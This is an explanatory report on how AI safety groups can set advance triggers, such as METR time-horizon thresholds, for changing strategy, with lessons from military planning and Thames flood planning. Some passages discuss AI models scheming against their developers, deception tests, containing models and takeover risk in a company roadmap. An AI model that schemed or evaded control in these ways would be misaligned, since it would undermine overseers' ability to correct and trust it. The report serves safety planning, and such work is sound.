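# Trigger points for changing AI safety strategy as evidence about timelines arrives

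## Why AI safety strategy depends on timelines, and what a trigger is

AI safety is the field concerned with preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over systems more capable than people. People in the field disagree about how soon very capable AI will arrive, and forecasts keep changing. Most safety work takes months or years to have any effect, so what is worth doing depends on the expected date. A group can wait to see how the evidence develops, or it can decide in advance which observation, called a trigger, will make it change its plan.

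### What safety groups do, and how long it takes

Technical researchers study how AI models work inside, look for ways to train models to behave as their developers intend, and test what models can do. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), for example, measures the abilities of new models and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Policy staff advise officials and draft rules. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published tentative proposals for US regulation in August 2026, and its member Daniel Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee at the end of September. Advocates try to persuade the public through the press and campaigns. Other groups train people through programs ranging from short fellowships to doctorates. Grant-makers pay for much of this work, and a funder's view of the future tends to spread to the groups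 it funds.

These activities differ greatly in lead time, the time between deciding to start an action and its first useful effect. A doctorate takes around five years, and the graduate's best work usually comes later. A new institute needs money, premises and senior staff before officials have any reason to listen to it. A campaign over a bill due for a vote in the spring must have its effect by then. An evaluation can be quicker. METR's staff need at least one to two weeks for a standard measurement of a new model, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

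The best mix of training and policy work depends on when very capable AI is expected to arrive. Suppose that a year of one person's time spent training researchers is worth V if the AI arrives after the trainees have begun to contribute, and nothing if it arrives before. A year of policy work is worth W in either case. Let p be the probability that the AI arrives within the lead time of the training. Training is the better use of the year if (1 − p)V is greater than W. If V is twice W, for example, training is better only while p is below 1/2. The model is crude, because a near deadline can also raise the value of policy work, and late trainees are rarely worth exactly nothing. Even so, a longer lead time means a larger p under the same forecast. As forecasts shorten, policy work therefore becomes the better choice for a group that supervises doctoral students well before it does for a group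 that runs a ten-week course.

People in the field reason this way. *The Game Board has been Flipped*, a January 2025 essay, advised heavily discounting any plan that relies on several years of work, and being able to explain how present work could have an impact within the next few years. It gave higher priority to public communication, movement building and jobs inside the leading AI companies. It gave lower priority to work with the European Union and the United Kingdom, but mainly because of the change of president in Washington, so timelines were one of several reasons for the changes. Movement building is also an odd priority for short timelines, since movements usually grow slowly, and two people who share a forecast can still disagree about which work is quick.

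### Timelines and milestones

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. It is usually a probability distribution, such as a 20% chance by the end of 2027, 50% by 2031 and 80% by 2045. Reducing a distribution to one year causes confusion. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took the year as their prediction. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, while their medians, the dates by which they thought arrival as likely as not, were somewhat later. The two differ whenever a distribution has a long tail of late dates. For planning, a group needs neither of these dates but the probability that the capability arrives before its own work takes effect, which is the p in the sum above.

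People also use "timelines" to refer to different events. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the time until a system with particular capabilities exists, the time until it changes the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. Someone who hopes to influence a law cares most about the last, which could come before or after the others. Experts may disagree about both the probabilities and the model that would produce them, which planners call deep uncertainty.

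A capability milestone is a stated, observable level of AI performance or effect, such as "a public model completes half of all software tasks that take a skilled person forty hours." "AI becomes dangerous" is too vague to count because an outsider couldn't check it.

That example uses the most widely followed yardstick in these debates, the time horizon. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks, and records how long the successful attempts take. AI agents then try the same tasks, six times each. METR's staff fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. If s is the chance of success and t the human time, the curve has the form

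log(s / (1 − s)) = a − b · log t

where a reflects how able the model is and b how sharply its success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the t at which s equals one half, which works out as e^(a/b). METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always shorter: where b = 1, it is a quarter of the 50% figure. The straight-line relation to log t is an assumption, one that Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed when re-estimating the horizons of 26 AI systems.

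A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is by how long it takes people, not how long a model works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so the horizon does not mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people in the comparison are like new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project, and an employee who knows the code would be quicker. A thousand one-hour problems in a row count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. Almost all the tasks come from computing, and the error bars are wide, historically about a factor of two in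 each direction, as METR (2026) cautioned in January.

### Signposts, triggers and a group of ten

A hypothetical example illustrates the remaining terms. Ten people run a programme that trains two cohorts of ten AI safety researchers a year. Each cohort takes eighteen months from the first planning meeting to its first useful research: six to recruit, six to teach, and six for the graduates to settle into their jobs. The same staff know a few legislators and could instead write briefings and comment on draft laws, which has a lead time of about three months.

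The ten-person group watches the time horizons that METR publishes for public models. The time horizon is a signpost, an indicator they watch because a change in it could affect whether their present plan still makes sense. Another signpost could be the number of junior research jobs that AI companies advertise, because there is less point in training people for junior work if AI takes it over.

In December 2026 the ten write down a rule. If METR publishes a 50% time horizon of 80 hours or more for any public model, the director will, within thirty days, move five of the ten to policy work for a year. The other five will keep teaching, with one cohort a year instead of two, and the board will review the move at the end of the year. The trigger is 80 hours, or two working weeks. A trigger is the value of a signpost, fixed in advance, at which a specified change of plan begins. The whole rule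 is an if-then plan, since it names the trigger, the action, the person who decides and the deadline. A group that instead decides by judgment at the time relies on discretion. AI companies have their own if-then plans, called frontier safety frameworks, which publicly tie safeguards to capability thresholds. These cover how a company handles its models rather than where a small group assigns its staff.

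If the group changed its strategy, the programme would turn out ten fewer researchers, an experienced teacher might leave, and a partner university might find somebody more reliable. A group's switching cost is everything it loses by changing course, in staff, skills, reputation and unfinished work. The group would bear these losses for little benefit if the horizon passed 80 hours but AI research still needed people for another decade. That would be a false alarm, a trigger that fires although the situation it was meant to detect has not arrived.

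If the longest horizon is 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 80 hours about five and a half months later, in May 2027. With a month for the decision and three months of lead time, the first useful briefing would appear in September. A cohort that the group began to plan in December 2026 would produce its first research in June 2028. If AI able to replace human researchers arrives at the end of 2027, the briefings would come a little under four months before it and the cohort's research half a year after it. If it arrives in 2035, the cohort would have had seven years of useful work, and the switch would have left the field with ten fewer people. With a doubling time of seven months, the same rule would fire in October 2027 instead of May, because the trigger depends on measured progress rather than a fixed date.

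### Where things stand in December 2026

The starting figures in that calculation come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR on 20 November that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, put the doubling time at about seven months and the horizon of the best models at around 110 minutes. At the present pace a horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the older pace.

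Forecasts moved to earlier dates that same month, after METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up AI development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and dismiss its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of arrival before 2029 at only 50%. Mowshowitz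 thinks arrival in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards expecting early automation of AI research, but only moderately towards expecting progress to then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

Much of this rests on evidence that outsiders cannot inspect, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. There is also contrary evidence. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with company data on real work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,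 tried six models on everyday tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. METR also reports that agents do worse on messy tasks than on the tidy ones in its suite. The 27 hours is therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how much work a company can hand over to it, and a trigger set at 80 hours has the same limitation.

Safety groups find it hard to plan because very capable AI by 2027 has become a serious possibility but not a certainty. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it fails without a fallback should events take longer. People in the field have proposed four ways to handle this uncertainty. A group can fix its triggers in advance, as the ten trainers did, so that it decides before it is under pressure. It can judge the evidence as it comes in, on the view that nobody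 can foresee which signs will matter. It can act now, because a signal clear enough to convince everyone may come too late to use. Or it can spread its effort over all timelines, so that part of its work is useful whenever very capable AI arrives.

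## The case for fixing triggers in advance

Written triggers came to AI safety through the AI companies. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, worked with METR on the proposal that grew into the companies' frontier safety frameworks. He explained the general idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2024). In an if-then commitment, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if one of its models gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delay release or further development if they are not ready. A safety group that expects to change its work as AI improves can make the same sort of promise about its staff and money.

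### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky's example of a tripwire is an AI model's ability to coach an amateur through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The amateur went to college but lacks the relevant expertise, has perhaps $50,000 and six months, and would have, for instance, a better than 10% chance of success with the model's help. If a model has this ability, the company may offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The company must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A company that can't do both should not release or keep the model.

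Someone then has to find out whether a model has the ability. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would ask amateurs to build and release a weapon with the model's help. Laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute come closest, but they are slow and expensive, so companies mostly use quick tests that are easier than the real task. Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model is far from the tripwire, but a model that passes may still lack the ability. Karnofsky therefore recommended a buffer, so that safeguards start when tests suggest the tripwire is near, before there is proof. He also wanted outside auditors and eventually regulation, since he did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from chasing large commercial opportunities.

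In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looked for abilities that might appear fairly soon and could plausibly lead to a catastrophe costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Each description had to be precise enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. The safeguards also had to be difficult to put in place, because a company should adopt quick and cheap ones as soon as the risk looks at all plausible, without waiting for a trigger. One of his six candidates was the ability to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically, and most timeline forecasts are now predictions of when AI will reach that point.

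The rule about difficulty also applies to safety groups. A training programme that could easily spare one person for policy work should do so today. It needs a trigger for highly disruptive moves that it would regret making too early.

When Karnofsky wrote, three companies had detailed frameworks and sixteen had said they intended to have one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they couldn't rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require published frameworks. In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development when safeguards were not ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes this change. Karnofsky, who had joined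 the company, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that he now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he had believed, though he remains enthusiastic about public goals that push a company to act.

### Why settle it before the trigger fires

People who expect dangerous AI within two years and people who expect it never can rarely agree on what to do now. Karnofsky argued that they can agree on what to do if it arrives. Those who expect it soon will think they have secured real safeguards, and those who doubt it will think they have agreed to little more than some testing. The news site Transformer called the approach "worldview-agnostic" for this reason. Delay can also make an agreement impossible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some solutions are available only while nobody knows who will hold power once AI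 matches or exceeds people.

The same applies on a smaller scale to the ten trainers. In December 2026 none of them knows whose job will change if the horizon passes 80 hours, so they can discuss the rule as a question about the programme. By May 2027, a trainer teaching a new cohort will have a personal stake in the answer.

People can agree on a trigger while disagreeing about whether it will ever fire. Someone who signs because they are sure it won't may decide, if it does, that the measurement was faulty. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points to climate negotiations, where disputes over thresholds have blocked joint action. A group can reduce this risk by using a number that somebody else publishes, which leaves less to argue about later.

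Another reason for if-then commitments in the same paper is that they settle who acts and how without a prediction of when. A company that has named the safeguards it will need can start hiring for them without a date. Anthropic said that its security and other safety teams had to expand hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next threshold. Karnofsky also credits the policy with much of the company's success in blocking jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, on weapons questions. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate, and a publicly declared goal gave them a reason to. Karnofsky has a stake in these policies, since he helped design them and advised Anthropic on its own, but he is frank about what went badly. The goals for much more capable models were so far out of reach that they produced no urgency, and staff felt pressure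 to judge that models had not crossed the threshold. He concluded that such goals work when they are ambitious but achievable. A safety group's plan should therefore call for work its staff can do in the time available.

### A plan for the group of ten

A company tests its own models, and if it holds back it may lose customers to a less careful rival. A training programme relies on other people's measurements, but it can move five people without falling behind a competitor. No regulator will check whether the programme followed its written plan, though a funder can supply some of the missing pressure by promising in December 2026 to release a grant for policy work when the trigger fires. Funders can also write their own triggers, such as one that moves a fifth of next year's training grants into policy. One funder's trigger could move a dozen groups at once, so a false alarm would harm the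 field far more than a mistake by one group.

The company documents are a good source of fields for the plan. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) credits them with clear triggers, named decision bodies and documentation requirements. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers stop certain work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and resume only after reaching stated safety thresholds. Most plans for changing course have no such condition for going back. A full plan for the ten has eight fields.

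| Field | What the group of ten writes |
|---|---|
| Signpost | The longest 50% time horizon of any public AI model |
| Trigger value | 80 hours |
| Source of the measurement | METR's published central estimate; if METR stops publishing, the board chooses a replacement within a month |
| Action | Five staff move to policy work for a year; the other five teach one cohort a year instead of two |
| Budget | $100,000 from reserves for legal advice and travel, plus the money saved on the second cohort |
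| Person who decides | The director, or the deputy if the director is away |
| Deadline | Thirty days after METR publishes |
| Condition for reversing | After a year, the five go back to teaching if METR has corrected its figure to below 80 hours, or if no public model has reached 160 |

At the pace METR reported in November, the horizon would pass 160 hours within four months of the trigger and reach roughly 800 hours within a year. The reversing condition, a horizon still below 160 hours a year after the trigger, would therefore be met only if progress slowed drastically.

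The trigger value depends on an assumption about when the work stops being useful. Suppose the ten believe that the decisions they hope to influence will be over by the time the horizon reaches 160 hours, or four working weeks. As before, they need four months between the trigger and the first useful briefing. If the horizon doubles every d months, the trigger should be no higher than

160 × 2^(−4/d) hours.

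With a doubling time of four months, the trigger should be 80 hours. With the older doubling time of seven months it should be 108 hours, and with the current 3.6 months it should be 74, so the group's 80-hour trigger is about twelve days too late at the current pace. The group therefore needs an estimate of how fast AI is improving, but not a forecast of the year in which AI will reach a given level.

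METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for smaller developers, has a developer watch a few simple conditions and begin intensive testing only when one of them fails. The ten could do something similar by adding a preparatory trigger at 40 hours, which would fire in late January 2027 at the current pace. The director would then choose the five people and have them draft two briefings, which would save most of the month set aside for deciding. The director should choose them only after everyone has accepted the rule, because it helps if people don't know whose job will change when they agree to it.

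### Waiting for harm or acting on a precursor

Nothing happens under an if-then plan until the "if" comes true, so critics call this kind of planning reactive. Whether they are right depends on the trigger. Under a reactive trigger, a government might regulate AI's help with biology only after somebody has made and used a weapon they could not have made without it. Under a proactive trigger, it would act on a precursor, such as a controlled study in which volunteers with an AI model complete the hard steps of a safe but comparable task and volunteers without it fail. The same choice arises for AI that improves itself. Officials could wait for proof that an AI system had advanced the state of the art faster than its developers could have alone, or act when a model shows most of the skills it would need to do that.

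Reactive triggers, which wait for harm to occur, are much easier to get people to accept, because the evidence will be clear and nobody has to spend anything until then. But the first harm could be the catastrophe. Proactive triggers require someone to pay for tests before any harm has occurred, and the results may be unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) found the safeguards affordable, but conceded that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

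This suggests that a precursor is a good trigger for steps a group can take alone but a poor one for steps that depend on others. The ten can move five people when the horizon reaches 80 hours without needing to persuade anybody that danger has arrived. If they also want a legislature to pass a law, they could draft the text after the first trigger and hold it until an incident makes legislators want such a law. Much of the field's advocacy has had a similar purpose. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that many safety advocates had until then sought policies that kept options open or would "tee up a fast reaction in the future." That month, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* went beyond the company's earlier support for transparency laws and called for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous releases. It cited the company's model Claude Mythos Preview,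 which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities.

### Plans that depend on safety research

A policy group needs to watch progress in safety research as well as capability, because both affect what it should ask for. A law that requires companies to test whether their models are trying to deceive them does little good until somebody has a test that works. Until then, policy staff would do better to ask for measures that don't need one, such as stronger security. Similarly, a good measure of how dangerous a model's abilities are would let legislators write rules that apply only to dangerous models. The ten could therefore add a second trigger, under which the policy staff start asking for compulsory testing once independent researchers have shown that a deception test works on the best models. Governments respond slowly, and a group that waited for the research before meeting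 any legislators would probably be too late, so only the specific demand should depend on the result.

A much more detailed plan of this kind accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, also drafted an alignment roadmap for a less fortunate world, in which a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months and its managers are willing to slow down for several months to reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

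Greenblatt and Larsen divide the roadmap into phases by capability. Preparation lasts until AI speeds up the company's research labour more than threefold, or can do virtually all the work of a fairly senior research engineer. The company then concentrates on containing its models and getting useful safety research out of them. It pauses when the models are capable enough to take over both AI development and safety research but people can't yet trust them to do so. It spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy, then hands over the work.

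They also list facts that would change these decisions. With a larger lead, the company could pause earlier and have time to work at the planned stopping point. If its rivals advance mainly by stealing its models, going slower does it little harm, because the rivals slow down too. If people can still control models beyond the stopping point, and safety research is limited by the models' ability rather than by people's capacity to check their work, the company should go further before it pauses. If it catches a model scheming (secretly working against its developers), it should reconsider where it uses the model, tell the public, keep records that would convince a suspicious outsider, and use the evidence to argue for an international slowdown. If its main tests for scheming turn out not to work, it should turn to methods that researchers have strong theoretical reasons to trust.

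The roadmap is a rough draft. Judged against the eight fields, it is strong on signposts and actions but weak on trigger values. It describes the pause but gives no number for triggering it. Its threefold figure for the speed-up of labour can't be compared with METR's October estimate that Anthropic was moving at about twice its historical rate, because that estimate measures overall progress. Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to behave much less reasonably than the roadmap describes, and they think an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan. The roadmap is still useful to a safety group that will never run an AI company, because it shows which research a responsible company would need at each stage. For example, a group could work out now what records would convince a sceptical government that a model had schemed.

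### If the plan names the wrong milestone

A plan written in December 2026 may track the wrong thing. Karnofsky conceded in 2024 that the most important risks might be ones nobody had thought of, and that much of the testing of the day could look ill-conceived after another year or two. The ten's plan covers only public models, so if a company kept its best model for internal use, AI could be doing most of that company's research while METR's public figure stood at 60 hours. Some changes also have no clear moment at which a trigger could fire. Karnofsky thought if-then commitments unsuitable for harms that build up through many small incidents, and a slow decline in demand for junior researchers would be just as hard to catch.

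He replied that many different threats call for the same safeguards, so preparing for the wrong one is rarely a complete waste. The same is true of the ten, whose five policy staff and friendly legislators would be useful whichever milestone came first. He also argued that companies should commit early and refine their commitments as they learn, because researching every threshold thoroughly could take years, and the dangers might arrive first.

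Refining the triggers requires scheduled reviews. Under METR's template, a committee approves each change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the developer publishes the change and keeps a log of old versions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has been in force since July. The first version dates from September 2023, the second from October 2024 and the third from February 2026, with smaller revisions in between. The ten need to review their plan more often than Anthropic has issued major versions, because at the current pace the horizon would grow about tenfold between annual reviews but less than double between quarterly ones.

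Frequent reviews can also defeat the purpose of the plan. Suppose that in April 2027 the horizon is 70 hours, a new cohort has just arrived, and the board raises the trigger from 80 hours to 150. The board may have good reasons, but it is back to using discretion. Karnofsky wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, not to change policies in general. The ten could approximate this by letting a lower trigger take effect at once and a higher one only after three months. The April decision would then take effect in July, after the old trigger had fired in May. The drawback is that if the board discovered in April that 80 hours was a mistake, the director would still have to move five people in May or break the rule.

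## Planning with signposts in defence and flood protection

A group that sets a trigger can still watch the wrong number, or watch the right one and start too late. Military planners have a method for choosing what to watch, and flood planners have one for deciding how early to start. Both methods were developed for plans that cover decades, so they are an odd model for a field whose main indicator doubles every few months. But planners have used them long enough to see fixed dates turn out wrong, which no AI safety group has yet had time to see.

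### What a plan takes for granted

The US Army used to plan its doctrine up to thirty years ahead by extending present trends into one most likely future. That was reasonable during the Cold War, but after the Soviet empire collapsed no single future was very likely. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes an alternative that RAND, a policy research institute, developed for the Army. Planners using it start from an existing plan and ask what has to stay true for the plan to work.

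Planners first list the plan's assumptions. Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organization's present operations or plans. An assumption is important if the organization would have to change those plans significantly if it were false. Few organizations write their assumptions down, so planners have to find them through documents and interviews. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), which introduces a later book on the method, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making.

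The planners then choose how far ahead to look and ask which assumptions could fail within that period. The events that would cause a failure need only be plausible, not predicted. For each vulnerable assumption, they define signposts that would clearly show it weakening. They also look for shaping actions, which are meant to keep the assumption true (or to make it fail, if failure would be welcome), and hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case it fails. To find hedging actions, they imagine a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed and work out what the organization would wish it had done.

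The ten trainers' plan assumes that somebody will want to hire junior safety researchers in June 2028, when a cohort they begin to plan now would produce its first research. None of the plan's eight fields states this assumption, and the 80-hour trigger tests it only indirectly, since employers might stop hiring juniors when the time horizon is 30 hours or still be hiring them at 300. The share of each cohort that finds research work within six months would be a more direct signpost, although it arrives late. As a shaping action, the ten could teach trainees to direct and check AI agents, so that employers still want to hire them. To find a hedging action, they would imagine that nobody hires juniors in 2028, and might conclude that one of them should start keeping in regular touch with legislators now. Neither action needs a trigger, because both need few resources and would be useful even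 if the assumption held.

Dewar and colleagues thought the method was most useful in very uncertain times and for mature plans with real budget limits, because planners without limits never have to make the choices that reveal their assumptions. They conceded that following a single plan over the years cannot prove that a planning method works unless a competing plan runs alongside it. Their evidence of success was that Army planners found the method useful. This is weak evidence, because planners may like a method that doesn't improve their plans.

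### How much change a measure can bear

A signpost can show that an assumption is failing without showing how much time is left to respond, and flood planners needed to know both. They usually planned a sea wall by estimating how far the sea would rise by some date and building for that rise, so each new climate projection meant revisiting the plan. In 2010, Jaap Kwadijk and other Dutch researchers instead asked how much sea-level rise an existing measure could withstand before it no longer met its objective. They called that amount an adaptation tipping point. It depends on the wall and the standard of protection people expect, so it doesn't change when the projections do. Projections are needed only to estimate when the sea will reach that point, which might be 2050 in a fast scenario and 2110 in a slow one.

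In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues built these points into a fuller method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners find the tipping point of every available measure and draw the possible sequences as a map that looks like an underground railway plan. Each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, and planners must switch to another line before then. The map also shows which early choices rule out later ones. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes such plans as combining low-regret actions now with long-term options for use if they become necessary. The Dutch Delta Programme, the national plan for water and climate, uses this kind of adaptive planning, according to *On the role of model-based monitoring for adaptive planning under uncertainty* (Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2016).

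Changing lines takes time, so planners have to start before the tipping point. If a measure fails when the sea has risen X centimetres, its replacement takes L years and the sea rises r centimetres a year, work must begin when the rise reaches

X − r·L

centimetres. Suppose that L is 30 years. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a monitoring report from the public body that manages flood risk in England, found that the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the Thames, rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. At that rate, work on the replacement must begin when the sea is 11 centimetres short of the limit. Under the highest of the UK's 2018 climate projections, which averages about 10.5 millimetres a year from 1990 to 2100, it must begin 31 centimetres short. Like the ten trainers, the planners need to forecast only the rate of change during the lead time,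 and the trainers' formula does the same job for a quantity that doubles instead of rising steadily.

### The Thames Estuary plan

London's flood defences have long lead times. After the North Sea flood of 1953, it took until the late 1960s to choose a site for a barrier, at Woolwich in east London, and builders started work in 1974, 21 years after the flood (The Greenwich Wire, 2026). The gates came into use eight years later, in 1982.

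Today the barrier and 330 kilometres of walls and embankments protect about 1.42 million people. The Environment Agency closes the gates when it forecasts a tide high enough to overtop the walls upstream. As the sea rises, the barrier can fail in two ways. It could become unable to hold back a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year, which the agency requires it to do. The gates could also close so often that engineers have too little time to maintain them, so the agency has set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. Higher walls upstream would reduce closures because the agency could let more ordinary high tides through. London needs a better barrier or somewhere to store the water to protect it against higher storm tides.

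In 2012 the Environment Agency and its partners published a plan along these lines, also called Thames Estuary 2100. They fixed the height the walls must reach at each stage and let only the dates change. They check ten indicators every five years, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls and the number of barrier closures, and revise the whole plan every ten years. The first full revision came out in April 2023. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the changes, and its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives the current deadlines.

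| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide what will replace or upgrade the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the replacement or upgrade working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise the upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

The fifteen-year change to the upstream date came from new inputs to the Environment Agency's calculation, not from an indicator crossing a threshold. The sea was rising at about the rate that the original plan expected, and in 2021 the agency had found no statistically significant increase in barrier closures since the gates came into use. But it had adopted the highest of the 2018 projections and raised its estimate of the present level of spring tides, the highest of the regular tides. Both changes bring the limit of 50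 closures closer, and the agency gave them in the 2021 report as reasons why it might have to raise the upstream walls early. A lower estimate of present storm-tide levels suggested that the first downstream deadline could slip, but the agency kept it at 2040.

Lead times also turned out to be longer than the first plan allowed. The agency had allowed 20 years between choosing a new barrier and needing it, and now allows 30. It raised the planning time for the downstream walls from five years to between ten and fifteen. Even if construction took no time, planning would therefore have to begin between 2025 and 2030, instead of in 2035, to meet the same 2040 deadline.

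The revised dates may already be too late. In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire relayed a Financial Times report that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the gates close more often than expected. According to the report, closures could reach 50 a year by 2035, fifteen years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take up to 30 years to build. If it took 30 years, the decision to build would be needed between 2020 and 2030, so a decision in 2040 would come at least ten years late. The agency replied that it was assessing its options, and its published deadline remains 2070.

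Some of the agency's preparations depend less on the exact date. It has kept seven options open, four of which are nearly equal on costs and benefits, and it will reassess them all by 2030. Because land near the river is scarce, it wants the right to use the land each option needs until it has chosen one. It has marked out areas of interest at two possible sites downstream, Long Reach and Gravesend Reach. In Dewar's terms this is a hedging action, and it is expensive if the land then goes unused.

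The agency also depends on other owners to meet its dates, because it maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences. A Victorian law lets it bring the walls in London up to standard and charge the owners, but it cannot force owners elsewhere to do the work. After the 2023 revision, the plan's advisory group asked the environment secretary for legal force in land-use planning, long-term funding and steady support for local councils, according to UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*. A funder that writes a trigger for a dozen grantees would have a similar problem if it never asked whether they could pay for the change the trigger calls for.

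### How long a trend takes to show

Monitoring helps only if it reveals a change early enough to respond. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* proposes four criteria: relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. For the trainers, a relevant signpost bears on whether their programme still works, and an observable one changes enough to stand out from the noise. A complete set covers the main ways the programme could fail, and a parsimonious set has no unnecessary signposts.

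The most relevant signpost is often hard to read. The barrier's limit is a number of closures, so closures are the most relevant thing to count, but the count varies widely with the weather and natural tidal cycles. Up to mid-2020, only three years had more than ten closures, with 24, 20 and 50. A trigger of "50 closures in a year" would have been a false alarm in 2014, because closures then fell back to ten or fewer a year. The agency therefore uses an average, which takes years to move. In 2021, with almost four decades of records, it could not find a trend. Five years later its officials were reportedly telling ministers to expect a replacement ten to twenty years early. Waiting for a statistically significant rise in closures would have used up much of the lead time.

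River flow trends are also hard to interpret. The Environment Agency found that 93% of the flow measures it analysed had increased over the past 30 years, but it could not tell whether the increases were natural variation. Records of 50 years or more gave stronger evidence of lasting change in about a third of the flows, some up and some down. Weirs and changes in land use probably caused most of these changes, but the longer records did not establish the cause.

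A trend in sea level can be detected sooner, though still slowly. Haigh, Wahl and colleagues (2014), in *Timescales for Detecting a Significant Acceleration in Sea Level Rise*, artificially extended real sea-level records to 2100 to estimate when an acceleration would become statistically significant. At some tide gauges, noise delayed detection until the late 2010s or early 2020s, according to *Determining if sea level rise is accelerating* (2014), a University of Southampton press release. Acceleration in ice loss is also hard to measure by satellite. Wouters, Bamber and colleagues (2013), in *Limits in detecting acceleration of ice sheet mass loss*, estimated that measuring it to a useful accuracy takes at least ten years of observations in Antarctica and about twenty in Greenland.

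Waiting is one remedy, but Haigh and colleagues concluded that the best way to detect a change early is to understand the natural swings, from year to year and over several decades, and subtract them from the record. The agency got its figure for the long-term rise by having researchers at Southampton do something similar for the Thames gauges. A group that watches AI benchmarks can apply the same idea by running old models on each new set of tasks, so that it doesn't mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.

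### Capability-based planning for AI crises

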